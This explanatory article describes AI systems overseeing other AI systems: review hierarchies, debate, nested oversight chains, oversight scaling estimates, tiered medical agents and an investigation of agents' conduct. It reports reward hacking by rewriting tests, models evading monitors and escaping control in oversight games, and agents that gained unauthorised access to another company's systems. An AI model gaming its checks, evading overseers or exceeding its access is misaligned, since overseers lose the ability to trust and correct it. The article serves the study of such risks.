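# Hierarchical, adversarial and red queen arrangements of AI systems for mutual control

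## What does it mean for AI systems to keep one another in check?

Mutual control of AI systems is the use of some AI systems to check, limit or correct the work of others. Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to write prose and computer code. Many now work as "agents" that run commands and use tools for hours with little human help. Developers used to rely on people to read the models' output. As the output grew, researchers and companies began using other models to check it before it reached the people responsible for it. A person or AI system that checks another system's work is called an overseer, and the system being checked is called the overseen system.

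These proposals take three recurring forms. A hierarchical arrangement puts overseers in levels. An adversarial arrangement gives two systems opposed rewards, so that one gains by exposing the other's errors. In a red queen arrangement, the checking system and the system it checks keep changing in response to each other.

### Why people cannot do all the checking

The strain is clearest in software, because AI already writes most of the new code at the leading AI companies. The company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's new code in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) reports that changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September.

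Public projects show a similar pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared open-source AI projects from 224 organisations in early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In the later period, the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, so the drop does not prove that people read less. But reviewers still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, which suggests that they kept up the habit of review but did it less thoroughly.

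Human reviewers' attention also wears out over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. They caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so having a person review what it let through would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic sells the automated check, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. Still, users of the real product approve 97% of permission requests.

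Hiring more reviewers would help with volume and fatigue, but less with work that no available reviewer understands. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats such work as a separate limit on human supervision, alongside agents that act faster than a person can review. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, concludes in his newsletter *Import AI 440* that AI will have to police AI, because no team of people could analyse so many consequential actions so quickly.

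Bodkin and colleagues resist that conclusion. They want independent auditors to pick pieces of AI-assisted research and question the people responsible, who must explain the work without AI help. Sampling makes this practical. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits for the same chance. These audits can reveal that a laboratory is losing its understanding of its own work, but they cannot stop an individual bad change, and companies have turned to AI reviewers for that job.

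Having a model do the checking is useful only if checking work is easier than doing it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that it often is. Writing a correct change takes a broad search, but one well-chosen test may be enough to show that a change is wrong. Their reviewer model used a small fraction of the computation that the writer had used, yet it found a large share of the serious faults that people had already confirmed. This comparison could not measure how many faults both the people and the model had missed. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computation, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

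### Training by reward

Developers shape much of a model's behaviour through reward. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score for a code change may come from automated tests, human ratings, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict human ratings. Because the algorithm uses only the score, the developer's intention affects this training only to the extent that the score reflects it.

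Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. A model told to make a failing test pass can repair the program or rewrite the test so that it never fails, and a careless scoring procedure gives both full marks. Bodkin and colleagues count faked tests and incomplete implementations among the known cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn of a milder form, in which a writing model trained too hard to satisfy an automated checker becomes overcautious or stylised in a way that frustrates users. OpenAI therefore treats the checker used in training and the reviewer its engineers see as separate jobs. The risk applies to every arrangement that follows, since an AI checker whose verdicts are used in training is itself a scoring procedure, with errors that the overseen system may learn to exploit.

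### Games, equilibria and ratings

Game theory has terms for situations in which two models' rewards depend on each other's behaviour. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. An equilibrium is a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

A small invented game shows how the two ideas fit together. A writer can work carefully or cut a corner, and a critic, meaning a model that looks for faults in another model's answer, can inspect closely or skim. The points move as follows:

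| | Critic inspects | Critic skims |
|---|---|---|
| Writer cuts a corner | 3 points to the critic | 1 point to the writer |
| Writer works carefully | 1 point to the writer, for the false alarm | no points move |

No fixed strategy is stable in this game. If the critic always inspects, the writer does best to be careful. Once the writer is careful, the critic does best to skim, and then the writer gains by cutting corners again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, with the writer cutting corners one time in five and the critic inspecting one time in five. At those rates, 16% of all changes contain a cut corner that the critic missed by skimming. If the reward for catching a fault rises from 3 points to 8, both rates drop to one in ten and that share falls to 9%. An equilibrium can therefore be stable without being good, and how much bad work it contains depends on the payoffs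 the designer chooses.

Progress in such contests is hard to judge from wins alone. If a critic wins half its contests in both May and June, it may not have improved, or both it and the writer may have improved a great deal. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, measures players' strength on a common scale. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, its expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. The rating measures success at the game as scored, so a model that has learned to mislead the judge gains points as readily as one that has learned to find real faults.

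### One code change, checked three ways

Suppose a model has written a change to a company's payment software, and the company must decide whether to accept it.

In a hierarchical arrangement, each level of overseers is responsible for the level below or for a more capable successor. For example, a small model can review a code change, accept it if it is plainly harmless, and pass doubtful cases to a stronger model, which sends the hardest ones to a person. The process Wang describes at Anthropic is similar. Automated tests run first, then AI agents search the change for bugs and a separate AI review covers security. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, then estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Changes to some parts of the code always go to a person. Between June and September 2026, the number of accepted changes to the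 product more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to undo fell by more than 40%. The company also improved its reviewers and other safeguards during that period, so these figures don't show how much the layering contributed.

Hierarchies can also be arranged in order of increasing capability. In nested oversight, a trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one, which, once trusted, checks an even stronger one. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a chain of overseers of this kind.

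An adversarial arrangement would instead set a critic against the writer of the payment change. The critic earns reward for each fault it establishes, and the writer loses the same amount. A judge, who may be a person or a model, decides whether each fault is real, and that decision sets the reward. The hope is that judging a claimed fault is easier than finding one. A manager who could never audit payment software might still follow a demonstration that the new code refunds the same customer twice. In debate, the best-known scheme of this type, AI systems argue for and against a claim before a weaker judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes a human-judged version in which the judge assesses the arguments rather than the underlying task. The opposed rewards are essential to an adversarial arrangement, because a critic that earns nothing by finding faults is an ordinary reviewer.

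Under a red queen arrangement, the company retrains both models after every round. The reviewer trains on the faults it missed, and the writer on the faults the reviewer caught. Next month's reviewer therefore faces a different writer, whose remaining errors are the ones last month's reviewer was worst at finding. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis about species that evolve against one another, which he named after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run to stay in the same place. Clark describes a version built at the Japanese company Sakana, where a language model wrote small programs meant to crash each other in a shared block of memory. Each new program had to face the champions of all earlier rounds, which guards against the circular chase in the invented game, where each player responds only to the other's latest habit.

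These terms describe different features of a system, so one design can have several of them at once. Hierarchy describes who reports to whom, adversarial describes how the systems are rewarded, and red queen describes their repeated retraining. Debate is often combined with self-play, training in which one model, or copies of it, plays both sides of a contest. Two copies argue over the payment change, the judge's verdict sets the reward, and the updated model then supplies both debaters for the next round. Each round is adversarial, and the retraining between rounds makes the series a red queen arrangement. A hierarchy may also use critics at each level. In Anthropic's review process, some agents hunt for bugs and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. Recursive reward modelling, a training method that *Trustworthy Agentic AI* summarises, arranges reward models in levels, with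 human judgement at the top.

### What must already be trustworthy?

Adding a checker moves the problem of trust somewhere else. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that AI agents that monitor other agents are exposed to the same risks as the agents they watch. Spotting a problem also does not by itself prevent it. For each arrangement, we therefore need to ask what must already be trustworthy for the check to work.

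For the payment change, a hierarchy depends on whether the lowest reviewer can tell when it might be wrong. If it grades a dangerous change as routine, the case never reaches the stronger model or the person above it. A contest depends much more on the judge, because a critic rewarded for persuading a poor judge will learn to persuade, whether or not the faults are real. Repeated retraining needs a fixed reference, because the writer and reviewer can drift together toward code that both rate highly but that fails customers. One remedy is an anchor, an unchanging set of cases with known answers, used to test whether a changing evaluator has improved.

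Sometimes the same AI model does the work and checks it. Trębacz and colleagues state that OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, and that the company watches for signs of the model gaming its own checks. This arrangement is common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, and only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

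### Two roots

In engineering, the idea of AI systems keeping one another in check grew out of a shortage of human judgement. As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined "scalable oversight" in 2016 as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively when training AI models. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues described the harder problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Engineers in this tradition start with a person they trust and look for ways to help that person supervise more than they could alone, through levels of helpers or through arguments that are easier to judge than the work itself.

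The idea's political origin is older and starts from distrust. James Madison, defending the proposed United States constitution in 1788, argued that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", so the officials in each branch of government should have both the means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. Courts with opposing lawyers and markets with competing firms rely on similar rivalry. The science-fiction writer David Brin has proposed extending it to AI, with rival systems that gain by reporting one another's misconduct.

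## How can a chain of overseers reach systems that people cannot check?

Nested oversight begins with an AI system that a person can check and ends with an overseer checking work that no person could follow. In *Chaining God* (2008, though the AI Alignment Forum dates it to 2007), Armstrong proposed such a chain for an AI that improves itself until it is far beyond human understanding.

### People at the bottom of the chain

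In Armstrong's design, the most advanced AI checks its own trustworthiness at each step, and a chain of gradually less intelligent systems, reaching down to people, checks it too. The lower systems keep running after stronger ones arrive, so they can continue checking. *A review of proposals toward safe AI* (Fox, 2011) contrasts this with a self-improving machine that verifies only that its next version has the same goals.

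Armstrong thinks people are very bad at predicting where some decisions will lead, but good at judging whether a result is acceptable once they can see it. In this scheme, the AI would therefore work out the likely consequences of a proposed moral system, and people would accept or reject them. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong described this as reducing the hard problem of making an AI friendly to the "somewhat easier problem of trust".

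People would still have to rely on the AI's own account of the consequences, so a misleading account could lead them to approve a bad system. The intermediate overseers are meant to catch this, but each faces a smaller version of the same problem, because it has to assess a system somewhat more capable than itself. The chain also needs a trustworthy first system, which people have to build without the chain's help.

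Armstrong himself called the procedure "political and imperfect", because the result would depend on what people decided along the way and how they decided it. A summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong lists several drawbacks. Each new system could improve only as far as its creator could understand it, which would slow development, and every restart would have to begin with something simple enough for people to follow. The chain would learn only from present human values, so Armstrong doubted that it would produce anything near the best possible future. He also listed ways the idea might fail entirely.

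### Building a stronger overseer from copies of the model

Armstrong's summary does not explain how to train the systems in the chain. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a training method called iterated amplification. A person works with several copies of the current model, and the team does slightly better than one copy would alone. The model then learns to match the team's answers by itself. Copies of the improved model join the person for the next round, so the model learns from a better team.

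Suppose a city is choosing between two designs for a transit system. A person could ask one copy of the model to compare their costs, another to compare their usefulness, and another to look for risks. Each question splits into smaller ones. Usefulness, for example, depends on which routes and groups of passengers each design would serve badly. The person then decides how much each consideration should count. There is no outside score for a good transit system, so the model has to learn what one is from how the person combines the answers.

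The training has four parts:

1. The person receives a question, breaks it into smaller ones, passes them to the current model and combines its replies into an answer. The researchers record each choice the person makes.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person, which saves the person's time.
3. The imitator and the current model work together to answer a much larger set of questions.
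4. The current model trains on those answers until it can produce them without splitting the question up.

All four processes run at the same time. At first the model's replies are useless, and the person can answer only the questions that need no help. The model learns to copy those simple answers. Once it can, it gives the person reliable help with simple subquestions, so the person can answer slightly harder questions, which the model then learns to answer too. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an enormous team of copies of the person would have concluded.

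Christiano and colleagues tested this on five small computational problems. In one, the model had to predict where an item would end up after many repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items. To find its position after 16 shuffles, the team first asks for its position after 8, then asks where an item starting there would be after 8 more. The model learned all five problems almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split up a question, while direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

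The shuffling problem also shows how errors can build up. An answer about 16 shuffles is right only if both answers about 8 shuffles are right, and the researchers found that accuracy fell slightly with each added layer of questions. If the model answered questions about a single shuffle correctly 99% of the time, and nothing corrected its mistakes, it would answer questions about 32 shuffles correctly only about 72% of the time. The real training avoided such a collapse because the team could answer the shortest questions without the model's help, and the model's accuracy on them soon approached 100%. A question about economic policy doesn't break down into simple questions that anyone can answer so reliably.

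A hand-written program played the person in all these experiments. Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can break interesting real-world problems into parts. Their method assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. They defend this assumption by arguing that the copies have an easier job than a human organisation. The copies can work one after another, and even a very inefficient team is useful if it does a little better than a single copy. They also have no office politics, because each copy has learned only to solve the problem it receives. That last advantage depends on the training having worked, because if the model had picked up an unwanted goal, every copy would share it.

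The basic method includes no check for such a goal, since the model only learns to imitate the team. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and copies of the model also inspect the model being trained whenever the training target changes. The team then oversees the model as well as teaching it, although copies of a model may be poor at recognising a fault they share.

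### Using each agent to judge the next

In recursive reward modelling, AI helpers assist a person with judging work. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start with a task that people can evaluate unaided. A person rates the results, those ratings are used to build a reward model, and the first agent is trained to score well with it. That agent then helps the person evaluate a harder task, perhaps by summarising a long document, finding relevant facts or solving a small problem the person gives it. The person's assisted ratings are used to build a new reward model for training a second agent, which then helps the person evaluate a third.

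"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take a person too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each helper has an easier job than the novelist, and people can judge a plot summary without being able to write a good novel. The scheme only works if helping to judge a task is easier than doing it. Otherwise, the person would need a helper as capable as the agent under review.

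Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn what users want accurately enough, and that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. For example, a route that visits every town on a map exactly once can be very hard to find, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. They admit that evaluation is not easier for every task. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard as working it out. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to come up with.

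The person must also divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out. If the novelist's helpers check plot, grammar and character, but none of them looks for copied passages, the agent can earn a high score by copying. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for aspects it has missed. As the tasks become harder, the person does less of the evaluation and relies more on these agents, so omissions become harder for them to notice.

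The paper leaves open whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next, but expresses the hope that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, could keep small errors from growing. If so, the argument for the whole chain would resemble a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds for the number 1, and that whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next. But induction needs each step to preserve the property completely, so the proof fails if an agent is only almost aligned with what people want and trains a successor almost as well aligned as itself.

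An experiment with Atari games, which Leike and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, shows how an error can grow. The researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its score in the actual game collapsed. Continued feedback from people can close such loopholes as the agent finds them, provided that someone can see the real score. A chain of overseers is meant for systems that people cannot check, so nobody can see the real score in its later stages.

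There is still little evidence that recursive reward modelling works on realistic tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* concludes that it is too early to rank the method against debate or against models that grade each step of reasoning. Step-by-step grading has done well in mathematics, where steps often have checkable answers, but the steps in agents' open-ended work usually don't.

### Reports that pass up through the levels

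Even if the training succeeds, someone still has to understand what the whole system is doing. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) suggests building AI systems to serve as "middle management", reading the work of the systems below them and writing reports for other AI systems or for people. The head of a large company similarly reads summaries from a few managers, asks for more detail when something looks odd, and can question people further down. If each overseer reads reports from ten others, three levels of reporting put a thousand systems under one person.

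One concern is that nobody would oversee the combined effects of many AI systems. For example, AI systems might make huge numbers of business deals that are each profitable but together cause severe pollution or exhaust a resource. Without good reports, a government could demand more human involvement and lose much of the profit, or allow the deals and risk losing control. Cheap, readable reports would let it keep humans involved while losing less of the profit. They would also leave a record for investigators, like a company's paper trail.

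A readable report can still be false. Critch and Krueger say it is unclear how to ensure that reports reflect what the systems did and are not merely "rationalizations". Better reporting could even make matters worse, because an institution might use it to run a larger and more capable hierarchy while assigning too few people to read the reports. Those readers might miss an unprecedented danger or feel uncomfortable raising it.

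Critch and Krueger would rather have people at most levels of a hierarchy than only at the top. This would keep more people employed, preserve valuable human skills and make the system easier to govern. They compare the arrangement to auditing. California's tax authority could never inspect the books of every large charity, so the law requires those charities to hire independent auditors. People throughout a hierarchy could also be held responsible for its mistakes under existing law, although each person adds cost and delay.

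Critch and Krueger also consider AI systems that build other AI systems. They call a purpose "heritable" if both a system and its descendants serve it. Every chain of overseers needs this property, because a trustworthy system is of little use as a link if it approves or creates an untrustworthy successor. In 2020 they had no precise definition of a descendant, and they listed this as an obstacle to research.

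### The probability that a chain holds

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the idea in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat each check as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. The overseer has an Elo rating for catching, and the overseen system has one for evading. Under the Elo formula, the overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two ratings, and is about 9% if the overseen system's rating is 400 points higher.

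The next step is to connect these ratings to general ability, which the researchers measured with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of different models. They propose a curve with three phases. Below some minimum level of ability, a model cannot play the game at all, and small gains in ability make no difference. Above that minimum, skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability. Beyond a higher level, the model has nothing left to learn, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. In the middle phase,

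skill = s₁ + α(g − g₁)

where g is general ability, g₁ is the minimum needed to play, s₁ is the skill at that minimum, and α is the slope. A slope of 1 means that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill. The researchers fit separate curves for catching and evading. When they tried the idea on a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy, the ratings broadly followed all three phases, with some irregularities among the weaker models.

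A nested chain with n levels has n such games, and the last one is against the target system that people want to use. Since the chain fails if any game goes wrong, its chance of success is the product of the separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

### Why extra levels first help and then hurt

Suppose both slopes are 1, the target is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability (the general gap), and the target's rating for evading is 400 points above the first overseer's rating for catching (the domain gap).

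With these numbers, an overseer has a hidden advantage, a 400-point lead over an opponent of equal general ability. The target is 800 points more able than the first overseer. With a slope of 1, a system only as able as that overseer would be 800 points worse than the target at evading, so its evading skill would be 400 points below the overseer's catching skill. The lead shrinks as the opponent becomes more able. With n equal steps, each opponent is 800/n points more able than its overseer, so the lead at every step is 400 − 800/n.

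| Levels | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 | 85% | 27% |

Going from one level to two makes success much more likely, because winning two even games is much more likely than winning one nearly hopeless game. Four levels do better than two. But the overseer's lead can never exceed 400 points, however small the steps become, so no single step can succeed more than about 91% of the time. Beyond four levels, the small improvement in each step no longer makes up for having more steps that could fail. Sixteen levels would succeed only about 13% of the time.

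The best number of levels depends heavily on how large a lead the overseer has when both sides are equally able. If the domain gap were also 800 points, there would be no lead, and each overseer would be more likely to lose than to win. One level would then succeed 1% of the time and two levels 0.8%, so extra levels would never help. When the lead is very large, the best number of levels approaches one for every 174 points of general gap.

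Surprisingly, the best chain's chance of success in the model rises from 33% to about 83% if the general gap widens from 800 to 1,200 while the domain gap stays at 400. A target that is 1,200 points more able but only 400 points ahead at this game must be unusually bad at evading for its ability. Less able systems are even worse at evading, which makes the early steps of the chain very safe. The difference in general ability is therefore a poor guide to whether a chain will work unless we also know how hard the particular check is to evade.

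### Estimates from four games

To estimate the ratings for situations closer to real oversight, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other. They then calculated how well the best chain would do in each game if the target were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
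|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a party game of bluffing | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault that another model put in a program | Both sides improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improved, attackers barely changed | 9.4% |

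Debate's success rate of 51.7%, though far higher than the others, is close to chance because a judge who guesses wins half the time. The researchers' estimates for Debate also settle near 50% as the gap grows. An overseer who guesses in the other three games almost never wins. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that Debate had the highest success rate of the four, but we can learn little from that ranking because the odds of winning by guessing differ so much between the games.

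In Wargames, greater ability helped only the overseers, but this game has the lowest estimate. Benefiting strongly from greater ability is not enough if the first overseer starts too far behind. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for checks in which overseers start ahead and also gain more from greater intelligence.

Backdoor Code seems to have the opposite problem, since greater ability helped the attackers more. Stronger models more often produced a fault that worked, but the overseer was about as likely to catch a working fault whichever model had written it. Part of the attackers' improvement therefore came from better programming. We cannot tell from this experiment whether that improvement will level off once every model can do the programming reliably, or whether later models might also begin to hide faults better.

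### How far to trust the estimates

The researchers measured single games and multiplied the results, but never ran a whole chain. Multiplying assumes that each step is independent of the others, and real steps might not be. If the same conditions make every step easy or every step hard, the chain will hold more often than the product indicates, because it needs every step to succeed. The product will be too high if a system can pass its check with a small flaw and then, as an overseer, check less well than its rating implies. Leike and colleagues left open this same problem of accumulating errors.

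An overseer can also win one of these games without producing a trustworthy overseer for the next level. In Backdoor Code, the overseer wins by catching a model that has done something bad. The next level of the chain needs a model that will do its job well, so someone would still have to repair or replace the one that was caught. The calculation counts the win as if that work were finished.

The estimates for a 400-point gap also extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The strongest model in the study had a general rating of 1377 and the weakest had 1103, a difference of only 274 points. The researchers ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. If overseers or attackers have reached a flat part of their curve, the old slopes no longer apply.

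The attackers were ordinary models told to play a part. Engels and colleagues say that models trained to behave badly over a long period would make a more realistic test, but they could not retrain the companies' private models. An AI that writes a clever escape plan in a story might be unable to carry it out, but a system with a real reason to avoid detection might try harder than one playing a role. The percentages are therefore best read as examples of what the method can produce, and are less reliable than the arithmetic of the chain.

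### How long control would last

A developer would not run such a chain only once, because each new generation of systems would need another. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this repeated risk. Suppose each round has the same probability p of failing, a single failure means a permanent loss of control, and rounds happen at intervals of τ. After a time t, the chance of still being in control is (1 − p)^(t/τ). The half-life, the time after which this chance has fallen to one half, is

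t½ = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

At a 10% chance of failure per round, the half-life is about 6.6 rounds. With a new round every month, the chance of having lost control would reach 50% in less than seven months. Cutting the risk to 1% per round would raise the half-life to about 69 rounds. Holding rounds half as often would double the time without making any single round safer, which is a reason to build new systems less often. At the 51.7% success rate in the Debate estimate, the half-life would be about one round.

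Engels and colleagues call p the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly supported the first nuclear test once he had estimated that its chance of igniting the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000. They also cite safety targets from other industries, such as the American limit of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of operating a nuclear reactor. None of the chains they estimated comes close to such a standard.

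Assuming a constant p understates the risk if the overseen systems improve faster than the first trusted overseer, because the researchers' results suggest that the risk per round would then grow. But the assumption also overstates the danger, because many failures would not be permanent, and a developer who noticed one could strengthen the next chain.

### Later work on single links

Later papers that use the model examine one overseer at a time. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) studies negotiations between AI models of unequal ability to find out whether the stronger ones actively exploit the limits of their weaker supervisors. It looks for deception in the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Unlike a win rate, this could show why an overseer lost.

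Overseers are also hard to score. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that a judge's accuracy can be misleading. Most current models usually tell the truth, so a weak judge who simply believes a stronger model will often be right without doing any oversight. The paper proposes comparing the reward a model earns when it argues for the true answer with the reward it earns when it argues for a false one. An overseer who believes everything gives the same reward in both cases. This measure suits a chain of overseers better, because the chain matters most when the overseen system has stopped being honest.

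*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method for supervising agents as they work that aims for a firmer guarantee. It combines rules for cautious action with conformal techniques, which are statistical methods that use earlier cases to control the error rate. A guaranteed error rate at each link would be a much better input to the product formula than a rating from a party game. But such guarantees usually depend on new cases resembling the earlier ones, and each level of a chain brings in a system more capable than the last.

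*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI systems that do safety research on other AI systems. It points out that nobody can measure alignment directly, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty. If these substitutes share a systematic error, or if someone combines the results badly, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The paper concludes that the systems doing this research must get it right the first time. Training them on human approval is not enough to achieve this, because people can approve work that is wrong.

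## What happens when AI supervisors are put to work?

Hierarchies simpler than the chains Engels and colleagues modelled are already in use, and researchers have begun to measure what the AI overseers catch and how much work they leave for people.

### A clinic staffed by language models

In a hospital, a nurse may deal with routine cases and send harder ones to a physician, who can call in a specialist. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, copied this arrangement with language models instructed to play the medical roles. Their system assesses the risk in a medical question or case in five steps:

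1. A recruiter model reads the case and chooses the roles it calls for, such as a nurse, a cardiologist or an ethicist.
2. A router model assigns each of these agents to one of three tiers and decides where the case should start.
3. Each agent in the starting tier gives a risk level (low, medium, high or critical), a number from 0 to 1 for its confidence in that level, its reasoning, and a yes or no on whether to escalate. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case.
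4. If any agent recommends escalation, or the tier agrees on it, the case goes to the tier above. The agents there can take the case or send it back with comments.
5. A final model reads all the opinions and discussions and writes the assessment.

One cautious agent can therefore start an escalation even if all its colleagues disagree. However, the tier above can refuse the case, which saves work but lets a mistaken refusal cancel a correct warning. The team is also fixed from the start. If the recruiter leaves out a pharmacist and the danger turns out to be a drug interaction, no later step can bring a pharmacist in.

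Kim and colleagues compared this tiered system with single models given various instructions, groups of models that voted or debated, and earlier teams of medical agents. It came first on all five sets of test cases when every method ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Test | What the system has to do | Tiered system | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Respond to unethical or unsafe medical requests | 4.85 | 4.81 |
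| Medical red-teaming | Answer appropriately when a prompt invites unsafe, false or private content | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| SafetyBench | Answer multiple-choice questions about physical and mental health | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Medical Triage | Allocate care in line with a stated ethical priority | 62.0% | 57.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resist harmful health requests that combine text and images | 90.3% | 89.2% |

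The leads on MedSafetyBench, SafetyBench and MM-SafetyBench are smaller than the spread Kim and colleagues report around the scores, so another run might reverse them. The lead in triage is more convincing, though the system did not choose the expected action in 38% of cases. AI models graded the MedSafetyBench and red-teaming answers, so the evidence for this AI overseer depends partly on the judgement of other AI models. Kim and colleagues also describe the MedSafetyBench score as a measure of harm, where lower is safer, yet they rank higher scores as better.

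The researchers used the same benchmark to test which tiers mattered. Removing the agents from any tier made the results worse, with the largest drop when they removed the three agents in the bottom tier and the smallest when they removed the single agent at the top. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because removing three agents is a bigger change than removing one. But another test gave a similar result. When the researchers gave every agent the same tier's duties, the team with bottom-tier duties did best and the team with top-tier duties did worst. The full system beat all of these teams. It did only slightly better than one model playing all the roles in turn, although its advantage in triage was about seven percentage points.

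Safety also depended on the order of the models. Putting the strongest models in the bottom tier and the weakest at the top was nearly as safe as using the strongest everywhere, and cheaper. The reverse order was less safe. The payment-software hierarchy resembled this reverse order, since a small model screened every change.

Kim and colleagues tested the system with bad overseers by replacing some agents with ones instructed to rate risks as low, excuse inaction and resist escalation. Safety scores fell as the number of these agents rose, but less than in two earlier systems without such tiers.

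The system can also refer cases to a human clinician. Agents often did this while reporting high confidence in their risk rating. When that confidence was above 0.9, they had mostly rated the referred case as high or critical risk. These referrals make sense, because high confidence that a patient is in danger is a good reason to call a doctor. But the same rule doesn't catch a dangerous case that an agent confidently rates as safe, so the clinicians would see the dangers the agents had recognised but few of those they had missed.

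### An investigation that relied on AI readers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the researchers' six days on OpenAI's premises.

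The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts how the investigators kept asking for more capacity until OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR puts the cost at roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

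Three people could not read this much material, so they gave most of it to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of these agents managed large groups of other agents, which reported their findings back. This arrangement resembled the "middle management" that Critch and Krueger had proposed.

At well over a thousand pages, the reports were too long for the investigators to check properly. They were also often hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked samples against the original records, but a message or piece of reasoning often made no sense without a lot of context. They therefore had to trust the agents to a substantial extent.

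Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators improved their instructions to the agents and got somewhat better results. They believe that a competent human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that no human team could have covered the material in the time available.

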